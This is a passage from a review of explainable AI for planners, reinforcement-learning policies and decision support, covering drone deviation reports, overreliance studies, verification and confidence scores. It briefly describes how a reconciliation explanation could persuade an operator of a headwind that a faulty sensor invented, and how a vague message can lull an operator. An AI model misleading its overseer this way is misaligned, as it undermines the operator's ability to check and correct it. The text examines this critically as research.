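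$$\pi=\arg\min_{p\,\in\,\mathrm{Plans}(\Pi)}C(p),\qquad \pi_\varphi=\arg\min_{p\,\in\,\mathrm{Plans}(\Pi\times\varphi)}C(p)$$

where *C* is the cost. The user sees both plans, the actions that differ, and the extra cost *C(π_φ) − C(π)*.

The running example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets. The best plan takes 20.0 units of time. In it, Tom drives up to a pallet, prepares the shelf there and drives off without the pallet, which Jerry later delivers. This can look like a mistake, and a user might ask why Tom doesn't load the pallet. To answer, the software adds "Tom has loaded this pallet" to the goals, and the planner returns a plan that takes 23.5 units, so leaving the pallet for Jerry saves 3.5 units. The comparison doesn't show the reason, which is that a robot can't prepare a shelf while holding a pallet. If Tom loaded the pallet, he would have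 to go ahead to prepare the destination and then come back.

A planner can also satisfy the constraint in a useless way. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Tom must load the pallet at the moment he would otherwise have left. In the resulting plan, he picks it up, puts it straight back down, and leaves Jerry to deliver it. Krarup and colleagues wrote a stricter constraint that requires the user's action to contribute to a goal. For a question about preparing a shelf that nobody needed, the alternative plan had a cost of 23.0 under the loose constraint and 29.0 under the strict one. The extra cost given in an explanation can therefore triple, from 3 units to 9, depending on how the software interprets the question.

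Sometimes the alternative is better. Planners usually have to stop before they find the best plan for a large problem, and when Krarup and colleagues put randomly generated questions to a planner, many of the restricted plans for the harder problems improved on the original. The method can therefore show when a user is right to doubt a plan. It is also fairly quick. In each test problem, the median question added less than four seconds to the planning time, though one question added almost two minutes. That is fine for reviewing a route before take-off, but an operator with half a minute can't count on getting an answer in time.

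Evidence from users is limited. Twenty volunteers explored the warehouse plan. Half saw the differences and costs highlighted, and half saw only the two plans side by side. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. Volunteers who saw the highlighting still wanted to know the reason for each action, which a comparison of costs doesn't give. They also spent an average of 24 minutes on a plan of a dozen steps, and had no decision to make afterward.

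For a task with risk, the comparison should report risk separately from other factors. Suppose the operator asks why the drone is heading for the edge of town rather than a sports field closer to the customer. The planner solves the problem again with the sports field as the destination. The parcel would arrive 25 minutes sooner, but the chance of a forced landing would rise from 0.1% to 2%. If the software reported only a single score combining delay and risk, the operator couldn't tell how many minutes of delay it had treated as equal to one percentage point of risk. This matters because she is responsible for the flight and might weigh the two differently.

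### Correcting the user's picture of the situation

Replanning suits a user who has an alternative in mind, but an operator who is simply puzzled may be missing a fact. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats this as the central problem. A plan that is best in the robot's model of the world can look wrong to a person whose model differs. In model reconciliation, the system looks for the smallest correction to the person's model that makes the robot's plan the best one in that model too.

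Let *M^R* be the robot's model, *M^H* the person's model and *π\** the best plan in *M^R*. An explanation *E* is a set of corrections, each of which brings one detail of *M^H* into line with *M^R*. The software solves

$$\min_{E}\;|E|\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi^*,M^H{+}E)=\min_{\pi}C(\pi,M^H{+}E)$$

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves or it may topple. To carry a block, Fetch plans to pick it up, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. A person who doesn't know that Fetch may topple sees no reason to tuck the arm. The person's model of the robot differs from the robot's own in three details, but the person needs only one correction, that moving requires a tucked arm. An algorithm finds this correction by starting with the person's model and trying sets of corrections until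 the robot's plan is the best one under the corrected model.

Such a short explanation can stop making sense of the plan when the person learns more about the robot. Tucking Fetch's arm also lowers its torso, and she doesn't know that either. If she later learns that Fetch can move only with its torso lowered, the plan will look wrong again, because she'll think it leaves out a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that holds up under any further correction to her understanding of the robot. The short kind seems right for an operator in the middle of a flight and the long kind for her training.

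The method assumes that the system knows the person's model, which it rarely does. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) replaces this assumption with a dialogue in which the robot offers an explanation and uses the person's response to work out what she believes. Contrastive replanning avoids the problem because the user's question already shows what she expected, but it requires the user and the planner to share a vocabulary. An operator can't ask for a route that avoids crowds if nothing in the planner represents a crowd.

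A more serious weakness for risky tasks is that Chakraborti and colleagues' algorithm only computes changes to the person's model, though they allow that the person may argue for a change to the robot's model instead. If the drone's wind sensor is faulty, the smallest correction is to persuade the operator of a headwind that doesn't exist. In *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022) object to accounts in which agreement just means that the user accepts the system's view. They want the user to be able to dispute both the facts and their relevance. For the drone, that means giving the operator evidence for the wind reading that she can check.

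### Explaining a policy that no one wrote down

Both methods need an explicit model. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in simulation, and learns from rewards which to choose. The resulting policy, often a neural network, selects an action for each situation. Many such policies rank actions by a single number *Q(s,a)*, the total future reward to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s* and then following the policy. An operator can see from these numbers that diverting ranks above continuing, but not why.

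Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, have the program keep a separate total for each type of reward *c*. The totals add up to the overall value, and two actions can be compared type by type:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a),\qquad \Delta_c=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Suppose a learned policy chose the drone's landing site, and its designers set a penalty of 1,000 points for a forced landing. At a risk of 0.1% the expected penalty is 1 point, and at 2% it is 20. The other figures in this invented example are of the same kind:

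| Reward type | Edge of town | Sports field | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a forced landing | −1 | −20 | +19 |
| Keeping clear of people | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Saving energy | −3 | −5 | +2 |
| Delivering on time | +2 | +12 | −10 |
| Total | −3 | −19 | +16 |

Real systems can have ten or more types of reward, too many for someone in a hurry. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore select the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together:

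$$\mathrm{MSX}^+=\arg\min_{M}|M|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|$$

Here the disadvantages total 10 points and the lower risk of a forced landing is worth 19, so the lower risk is enough by itself to justify the choice. The operator would read that the policy chose the edge of town because the lower risk of a forced landing outweighs the late delivery. The table also shows a judgment by the designers, who set the penalty for a forced landing at 1,000 points. With a penalty of 100 points, the difference in the top row would shrink to 1.9, and the policy would prefer the sports field.

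Split values can reveal faults in training. In an experiment by Juozapaitis and colleagues, a program in a simple treasure-hunting game stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its separate totals predicted that it would collect some gold first and the treasure afterwards. The training method had estimated each reward as if the program would then pursue that reward alone. The totals determined what the program did, so they explained its choices faithfully, but they were poor forecasts of what would follow. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that another training method learns the correct totals, at least when the problem is small enough for the program to store a value for every situation.

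*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested bar charts of these totals. Participants watched programs driving on a motorway or playing Pacman and had to work out each program's top priority, a task that measured understanding rather than performance. The charts helped, and helped more than a selection of decisive moments did. The programs were trained with the same method that had failed in the treasure game, so the bars may have been better evidence of priorities than of outcomes.

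A total also doesn't show when outcomes are expected. A score of −20 for forced landings could mean danger in the next minute or at the end of the flight. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) instead explains an action through the sequence of outcomes expected to follow it.

Another approach is to leave the policy unchanged and test it in a simulator. Developers change one feature of the drone's situation at a time and record when the policy's choice changes. Suppose the drone has 31% of its battery left, must land with at least 10%, and would use 20% to reach the customer in a headwind of 6 metres per second. If it flies at 20 metres per second through the air, it should continue to the customer in light winds and start to divert at a headwind of about 7 metres per second. If it also diverts in still air, the wind isn't the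 reason, even if its messages give wind as the cause. Developers can also keep the situation fixed and force a different action to see what would have followed. Krarup and colleagues describe a method by Madumal and colleagues that answers "why not B?" in this way, using an approximate model of causes and effects. Both tests are limited by how well the simulator matches real conditions. For example, a simulator without gusts between tall buildings can't show how the policy reacts to them.

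### Whether contrastive answers help

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested whether people are better off with contrastive explanations, which should be shorter and closer to what people ask. A BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent is a program that stores facts about its situation and a tree of goals, with alternative ways to reach each goal. When asked why it did X, the agent can list the goals X served, the conditions that made X possible and the preferences that ruled out other options. If the question is why it did X instead of F, the agent gives a contrastive explanation, which leaves out every reason that applies equally to both.

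In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches coffee from the office kitchen, which requires a staff card. The full explanation of why the agent took its own card has six parts, including that a colleague is out of her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. A contrastive explanation, of why it took its own card rather than a colleague's, has only two parts: the agent has a card, and it prefers to use its own. Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees and found that the longer the full explanation was, the more a contrastive one shortened it. Once full explanations had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation hardly got any longer.

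The results with people were more mixed. Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people recruited online, who read about a pancake-making robot and an unmanned aircraft helping with search and rescue. Each person saw full explanations, contrastive ones or none. When everyone later compared the two kinds side by side, they preferred the contrastive version in two of the six scenarios, the full version in two, and had no clear preference in the other two. People who had seen contrastive explanations trusted the systems somewhat more than those who had seen full ones. On a five-point scale, the median trust ratings were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the aircraft.

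Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. The wording may also have contributed, because in two of the three aircraft scenarios the full explanation described the aircraft as guiding a rescuer when it was delivering supplies.

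In one of the scenarios where people preferred the full version, an aircraft had agreed to guide a rescuer but flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. The contrastive answer explained why it did this instead of charging: "because I was not at the charging station". This is true but almost useless, since most people would wonder why the aircraft had left the rescuer. The contrastive version omitted the low battery because it was also a reason for charging. Winikoff attributes the result in a pancake scenario to a similar mismatch, and recommends letting users name the alternative.

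The study measured trust and belief, and both systems were behaving properly, so doubting them was a mistake. It can't show whether explanations would have helped people notice a system that was behaving badly. For an operator, noticing bad behavior could easily matter more than a small loss of confidence in a system that is behaving properly.

### A deviation report from start to finish

In the delivery drone example, with invented figures, software on the drone continually compares its position with the planned route and finds that it is 60 metres off course. The log shows that the planner produced a new route with a new landing site 10 seconds ago, so the departure was deliberate. If a gust or a navigation error had caused it, the operator would need a different message.

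Next the software looks for the cause. Three things have changed since the original plan: the headwind is 12 metres per second instead of the forecast 6, the parcel is 200 grams heavier than its label, and the air is colder. The software resets these to their planned values one at a time and reruns the planner after each reset. With the forecast wind, the route again ends at the customer's address. With the labelled weight or the forecast temperature, the drone still diverts, so the report should give the wind as the cause. This check fails when two changes are each enough to force a diversion, because the drone still diverts when only one is reset. The software would then have to reset them in pairs.

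The operator needs to know about this diversion because it changes where the drone lands and leaves her a choice. If the drone had gone around a crane and rejoined its route, a log entry would be enough. Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes propose a similar rule in *Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust*. They would give reasons only when a change affects what the person is about to do, because people who get explanations constantly stop responding to them. They haven't tested the rule, which they proposed after an experiment in which people searching for mines with a simulated drone found abrupt changes to their recommended path confusing and wanted reasons for them.

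How much detail an explanation should include depends on what the operator already knows. Her screen shows the battery level and the forecast but not the actual wind, so the explanation should include the wind and can omit the parcel's weight. Luebbers and colleagues suggest that an alert should also include the system's confidence.

Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) provide the most direct evidence on how much detail explanations should give in *Explainable Autonomy*, a study of unmanned vehicles in remote places where nobody can watch them. They had an expert talk through what a vehicle was doing and why, then used this commentary to build a model that links the vehicle's behaviour to possible reasons. They used the model to generate messages with different amounts of detail, which operators evaluated online. The best messages gave several possible reasons, each in few words.

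This makes sense for someone who can't see the vehicle but may have other information. If the drone had slowed down, "headwind likely, motor fault possible" would let an operator with a weather map rule out one of the two, whereas a single confident reason would discourage her from checking. But the reasons in the study came from an expert's account of the vehicle, so they were only as faithful as the expert's understanding of it. The planner has already isolated the cause of the diversion, so a second reason would only take up time.

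Finally, the message has to state what the drone will do next and what the operator can change. Baber and colleagues recommend that explanations give people something they can act on where necessary, and here the choice expires, because the sports field will be out of range in 30 seconds. A poor message would be:

> Route deviation. Path replanned due to updated environmental conditions. Energy use optimised. Flight remains within safety limits.

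Every statement in it could be true. The operator still doesn't learn where the drone is going, what changed or whether she has a choice, and the last sentence invites her to stop thinking about it. A better version is:

> This flight is diverting to Mill Lane and will land in 4 min. Both wind sensors show a headwind of 12 m/s, and the forecast was 6. Reaching the customer's address needs 35% battery, and 31% is left. You can choose the sports field instead within the next 30 s. The parcel would arrive 25 min sooner, but the risk of a forced landing would be 2% instead of 0.1%.

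The message takes around 12 seconds to read, which leaves her some time to decide. The information about the wind corrects her understanding of the situation, and the two battery figures show why the original route is impossible. The last two sentences give a contrastive explanation of the only alternative still open. She can also check the message against information the planner doesn't have. If she sees on the camera that a school is holding its sports day on the field, she can rule out the alternative immediately, even though the 2% figure doesn't account for the children.

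## How people use an explanation to accept or reject advice

The drone operator has spent about 12 of her 30 seconds reading that the drone is diverting to Mill Lane. In the time left, she has to compare the message with what she already knows and what she can see of the flight, then accept the diversion or choose the sports field. A surgeon with a risk estimate goes through the same steps more slowly. Something can go wrong at each step, including the first, because the user may not read the explanation at all.

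### From reading to choosing

Many people barely look at an AI's explanation before deciding whether to take its advice. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people online to predict which university students would drop out. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option, and 87% of participants missed it, even though the researchers had already excluded people who failed an ordinary attention check. In 45% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

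These participants had little reason to read on, because the AI had agreed with their first answer whenever the hidden instruction appeared. Across the whole study, participants took about half as long to make the final decision when the AI agreed with them. If the user and the AI have made the same mistake, the user probably won't read the explanation that might expose it.

Users who read the explanation compare it with what they already believe. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people think aloud as they judged either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or which profession matched an online biography. People with a strong view discounted the AI. One who knew something about truck drivers' pay ignored its prediction for a truck driver. People with a weak view studied the explanation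 more closely, but tended to accept the advice if they found nothing wrong with the explanation. That is a poor test, because someone who knows little about a case will rarely find anything wrong.

An explanation can also interfere with the user's own judgment. When the software highlighted the influential words in a biography, one participant complained that the colours made them "think less", and another scanned the coloured words instead of reading the text.

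The user then checks the explanation against the case itself. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a film review that praises the special effects and the theme, then concludes that the film was terrible. The AI classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. A reader who checks only the highlighted words will see that they are positive and accept the wrong answer. A user may also reject a right answer because the AI gave a bad reason for it. A surgeon who sees "recent heart attack" on the list of reasons can look up the date in the patient's record, but the list won't prompt her to look for something the program left out.

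When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants in Spillner and colleagues' study switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time, so they would have done about as well by always accepting the AI's answer.

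The format of the explanation seemed to affect how often participants switched, even when the information was the same. Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with a bar chart and 6.5 times as high with a written text. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who read the text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. These subgroups were small, though, and the researchers tested the texts and charts in a later round with a different AI, so the differences from no explanation may partly reflect those changes.

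### Counting mistakes and weighing them

Researchers usually sort these choices into four kinds:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

An explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice makes them more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. Whether that helps depends on how much each likelihood rises, how often the advice is right, and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

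Take an invented task with two options, in which the AI is right 80% of the time. Without an explanation, users accept 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. An explanation raises these figures to 90% and 60%. In 1,000 decisions, the results are:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 640 | 720 |
| Right advice rejected | 160 | 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 100 | 120 |
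| Wrong advice rejected | 100 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 740 | 800 |

With only two options, anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer, so accuracy rises from 74% to 80%. Now suppose that rejecting right advice costs 1 unit and accepting wrong advice costs 10. The average cost per decision is

$$\text{without: } 0.2\times0.5\times10+0.8\times0.2\times1=1.16$$

$$\text{with: } 0.2\times0.6\times10+0.8\times0.1\times1=1.28$$

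The explanation prevents 80 minor mistakes but adds 20 serious ones. People make fewer mistakes overall, but the outcome is worse if a serious mistake does more than four times as much harm as a minor one.

Even with the explanation, users prevent a good deal of harm by catching 80 of the 200 wrong recommendations. If they accepted every recommendation, the average cost would be 2.00. A researcher who measured only accuracy would wrongly recommend the explanation. She would also wrongly conclude that the users were superfluous, since the AI alone is right 80% of the time as well.

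Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes when chance affects the result. Suppose a program recommends surgery for two patients with identical records and a 5% risk of death, the surgeon accepts both times, and one patient dies. Judged by outcomes, accepting the advice was appropriate for the patient who lived and overreliance for the one who died, although the surgeon had the same information and did the same thing in both cases. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate if the user accepts advice only when the AI can be expected to do better than the user, and rejects it otherwise.

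That is a fairer way to judge a surgeon on a single case. It is harder to apply because it requires estimating how well the surgeon and the program each do on similar patients. When the task carries risk, the estimate must include how serious their mistakes are as well as how many they make. Over many cases luck evens out, and the four-way table becomes informative again as long as researchers report both rows.

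### Whether the explanation makes the answer easy to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. In their example, an AI reports that a maze has a way through, and the user can't tell whether it is right without solving the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the user can check whether it crosses a wall. The user then accepts the paths that cross no walls and solves the other mazes alone.

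If the AI is right a fraction *a* of the time, the user alone is right a fraction *h* of the time, and the user can always recognise a right answer, their combined accuracy is

$$a+(1-a)h$$

In Fok and Weld's example, a person who classifies 80% of images correctly works with an AI that gets only 10% right. Together they reach 82%. This is a small case of human-AI synergy, in which the two together do better than either alone.

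To test the claim, Fok and Weld listed 29 results from studies of people making decisions with explained AI advice. In 21 of them, the explanations didn't let people verify the advice, and there was no synergy. People did achieve synergy in the five where the explanation allowed verification, for example by showing a path through a maze or a passage from a trusted source that contained the answer to a factual question. In the other three, people achieved synergy with explanations that didn't allow verification, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

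The pattern may be too neat. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. That isn't always obvious, and they describe verification as a matter of degree. Still, their account explains why feature attribution has done so badly in these experiments, since its bars don't show whether the estimate is right.

In tasks with risk, people often can't fully verify advice because it depends on a probability. No one can check a 30% risk on one patient, who will either have the complication or not. The surgeon can still verify the inputs, and the drone operator can check on her screen that 31% of the battery is left. But the drone calculated the 35% needed to reach the customer, so she would have to trust that figure or have a second program calculate it.

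Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. If the operator can confirm that the battery won't last, the diversion is justified whether or not the planner diverted because of the battery. This seems right for one flight, but over fifty flights she also needs to learn when the planner goes wrong, and reasons it didn't use will mislead her about that.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

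People may not check an AI's answer even when they can. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is often a choice rather than a fixed weakness of human thinking. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and accept the advice when checking isn't worth it.

They tested this in five studies with 731 people, also using mazes. Participants had to find the real exit among four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, that path ran through a wall.

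In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy, because following a line takes far less effort than solving a maze of that size. When the researchers gave the path in words ("left, up, right") instead of drawing it, people accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

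The experiments support the effort account well, but the researchers used unusually helpful explanations, designed to show a flaw whenever the answer was wrong. A surgical program that underestimates a risk gives no such sign of its error.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put the trade-off into a formula. A person who cares about rewards, penalties and effort will accept the AI's advice without working on the problem if

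$$P_{AI}\;\ge\;P_H-\frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

*P_AI* is the AI's chance of being right, and *P_H* is the person's chance of being right if they solve the problem alone. *γ* is the reward for a correct answer, *β* is the penalty for a wrong one, and *λ* is what avoiding the effort is worth to the person. Suppose the reward and penalty are 1 each and avoiding the effort is worth 0.2. The fraction is then 0.1, so someone who would be right 85% of the time accepts advice that is right 80% of the time. If the reward and penalty rise to 10 each, the fraction falls to 0.01 and the same person solves the problem alone.

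People may still over-rely on advice when lives are at stake, because the formula uses the stakes for the person deciding, and a surgeon's mistake mostly harms the patient. Surgeons generally care a great deal about their patients, but a long list of patients and little time also make effort harder to spare. Holstein and colleagues name medical diagnosis among the fields that worry them for this reason.

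They also tried to correct the imbalance by paying people to solve problems themselves. In their experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. The screen showed an AI's answer and its confidence, but no explanation. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had solved the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

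| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people less likely to accept advice without examining it. The bonus on every image also led people to game the scheme. They often chose to solve an image themselves but then entered the AI's answer, which they had already seen, to collect the extra money.

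The gain in accuracy from the targeted bonus is much less certain. Overall, it is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is normally impossible to distinguish from chance with 60 people per group. Holstein and colleagues report it as highly significant, using tests that give more weight to participants with more precise results. The larger gain on images where people usually beat the AI is more interesting, but it needs to be replicated. Participants offered the targeted bonus also found the work more demanding and got through fewer images, which would matter on a busy ward.

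### What the user has to know already

Effort is wasted on someone who can't recognise a mistake. Chacha Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, prove a version of this. Let *X* be the case, *Y* the right answer and *g* the model. If software computes the explanation *E* from the model and the case alone, then

$$P(Y\mid X,g,E)=P(Y\mid X,g)$$

The explanation adds no information about the right answer beyond what is already in the model and the case. A user who knows nothing about the task does best by following the prediction, with or without an explanation. The paper's example is an alien who sorts news articles but can't read any human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model links this string of letters with sport, but can't tell whether the link makes sense.

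The result implies that explanations are useful only when users combine them with knowledge the model lacks. A surgeon may know that a feature is irrelevant, such as the word "portable" on a chest X-ray, or that the model has the direction of an effect backwards.

In an experiment by Chacha Chen and colleagues, 242 people were given a person's age and education and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000. They also saw an AI's prediction, with the more important of the two facts highlighted. For one group, the researchers replaced the names of the facts with "feature A" and "feature B" so that participants could not use what they knew about age and education. That group agreed with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 54% for people who knew what the features were.

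Among people who thought that education mattered more than age, 91% agreed with a prediction they found natural when the AI highlighted education, and 84% agreed with the same kind of prediction when it highlighted age. When the prediction went against their expectations, agreement fell to 25% or less. People's existing beliefs about the answer therefore affected agreement far more than the reason the AI gave. The researchers invented the predictions, so the study can't show whether people were right to accept them.

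Valerie Chen and colleagues did measure accuracy. They compared LIME's feature weights with explanations that showed the two most similar cases from the training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The AI was right on 62.5% of the cases participants saw.

| Accuracy | Alone | AI with feature weights | AI with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
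| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Showing people feature weights made them accept more right advice and more wrong advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing them similar cases produced synergy in both tasks, apparently by revealing whether the AI had been right on cases like the one at hand. When a participant's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, participants kept the right answer 13 times out of 15 if the AI had also been wrong on both similar cases, but only 7 times out of 13 if it had been right on both.

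This is hard to reconcile with the strict form of Fok and Weld's claim, since two similar cases don't verify anything. A participant who only copied the true answer of the most similar case would have scored 63% on income and 60% on profession. People did better by combining the cases with their own judgment of whether the resemblance was real. However, the evidence is thin, because each task had only 13 participants, most of them researchers and engineers, and the experimenters deliberately included more of the AI's mistakes than it usually made.

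A hospital could use this idea by adding the program's earlier estimates to its display of similar past patients. This would work less well for risks than for yes-or-no predictions. If the program estimated a 20% risk for a past patient who then had a complication, the estimate wasn't necessarily wrong. A surgeon would need to see the results for a few hundred similar patients to know whether complications occur in about 20% of the patients who are given that estimate.

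### Before or after the user's own judgment

Designers can also change when the explanation appears and whether the user has to think first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) adapts cognitive forcing from medicine, where tools such as diagnostic time-outs and checklists interrupt quick judgments to make clinicians reason about them.

In one experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI named the ingredients, suggested replacements, and gave the carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour as reasons. Some participants saw all this immediately, and one version also warned them when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs, which required them to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds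 for it. A further group had no AI.

Taken together, the forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, though people still accepted some wrong suggestions where they would have done better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a hospital that chose a design by asking staff which they preferred could easily pick the more dangerous one. The forcing designs also had a larger benefit for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists measure as "need for cognition".

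Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the forcing designs also made people accept right advice less often. Whether the designs are still worth using depends again on the costs. In the invented task, a design that brought acceptance of right advice back from 90% to 80%, and of wrong advice from 60% to 50%, would lower accuracy by 6 percentage points but reduce the average cost from 1.28 to 1.16.

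Other studies that asked people for a first answer had similar results. Spillner and colleagues cite a clinical imaging experiment by Fogliato and others, in which people agreed with the AI less often if they had answered first, and a large study by Green and Chen, in which answering first improved performance. In Spillner and colleagues' own data, the longer participants had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to change it. This reluctance helps people resist bad advice, but it also makes them less likely to correct their own mistakes when the advice is good.

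The surgeon can easily write down her own estimate before opening the program, then use the difference between her figure and the program's to see where to look. The drone operator can't do this, because she doesn't know there is a decision to make until the message arrives, and a 30-second wait would use up all the time she has.

Giving explanations only on request saves users' attention but depends on them suspecting a problem. Participants in Spillner and colleagues' study lost interest when the AI agreed with them, and such users would presumably not request an explanation. Critical warnings, such as one about a faulty wind sensor, should therefore appear whether or not the user asks for them.

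### Confidence scores, and evidence without a recommendation

Users want explanations in large part to help them judge whether to trust a particular piece of advice. A confidence score can help with this more directly, if it is higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) varied how well an AI's confidence scores separated its right answers from its wrong ones. They measured this as the chance that a random right answer had a higher score than a random wrong one. At 50%, the scores contain no information about whether an answer is right. The 110 participants watched moving dots for three seconds, judged which of four colours was most common, and then saw the AI's answer and confidence before answering again.

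| AI accuracy | Chance that the right answer has the higher score | Users' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 78% |

On their own, participants were right 53 to 57% of the time. With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, better confidence scores raised participants' final accuracy by 11 percentage points. The AI in the last row was right much less often than the others, but it helped people as much as the best of them and more than the rest. A hospital that bought the most accurate program without asking about its confidence scores could therefore end up with worse decisions.

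Fok and Weld's formula for a user who can always recognise a right answer gives a ceiling of about 84% for the fourth row and 81% for the last. People reached 78% in both, so they used the AI's confidence scores well but not perfectly. Unlike surgeons, they learned the right answer after each of 100 trials and could work out how reliable a score of 80 was. In Li and Steyvers' model, good confidence scores don't help a person who is only guessing, because that person has no better judgment to fall back on when the AI is unsure. This fits with Chacha Chen and colleagues' proof.

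The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. The system would give the evidence for and against each option and leave the user to weigh it. Because it wouldn't recommend an option, the user couldn't accept a recommendation without thinking. For the elderly patient, the system might show the surgeon good lung function and a fast-growing tumour as reasons to operate, and poor kidney function and the recent heart attack as reasons not to, with a similar list for treatment without surgery.

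Fok and Weld see this as a form of cognitive forcing that may prevent people from fixing on the first answer they see. Another of their maze examples, in which the user must find the closest of three exits, suggests why it could help. If the AI draws only the path to its chosen exit, the user can see that the path is valid but not that it is the shortest. Drawing the shortest path to each exit lets the user compare them. Fok and Weld predict, but do not show, that only the second display produces synergy. Similarly, a surgeon can't judge a 30% risk from surgery without knowing the risk of leaving the patient untreated.

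Reading evidence for every option takes longer, and the user can still choose badly if the program selects poor evidence or leaves out an option. The proposal also suits some tasks better than others. A surgical program can leave the choice entirely to the surgeon, but a drone with a failing battery has to land somewhere even if the operator doesn't answer, so its software needs a default landing site. An operator who knows the default has in effect received a recommendation.

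## What an explanation is worth when mistakes have unequal costs

An operator often has to decide what to do with a drone before anyone knows whether it has a fault. Her best choice is the option with the lower expected loss. For each option, she multiplies the loss from each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results.

Take a simpler case than the diversion to Mill Lane, with invented costs. A drone reports that it has left its route but gives no reason, and the operator can let it fly on or order it to land immediately. A landing costs 5, because the parcel is late and someone has to fetch the drone. If the drone has a serious fault and flies on, it crashes, which costs 100. In past flights, 4% of deviations signalled such a fault. The expected losses are

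$$\text{fly on: }0.04\times100=4\qquad\text{land: }5$$

She should let the drone fly on, although one such drone in 25 will crash. The two options would be equally good if the probability of a fault were 5%, since 5% of 100 is 5. That probability is her action threshold, and above it she should order a landing.

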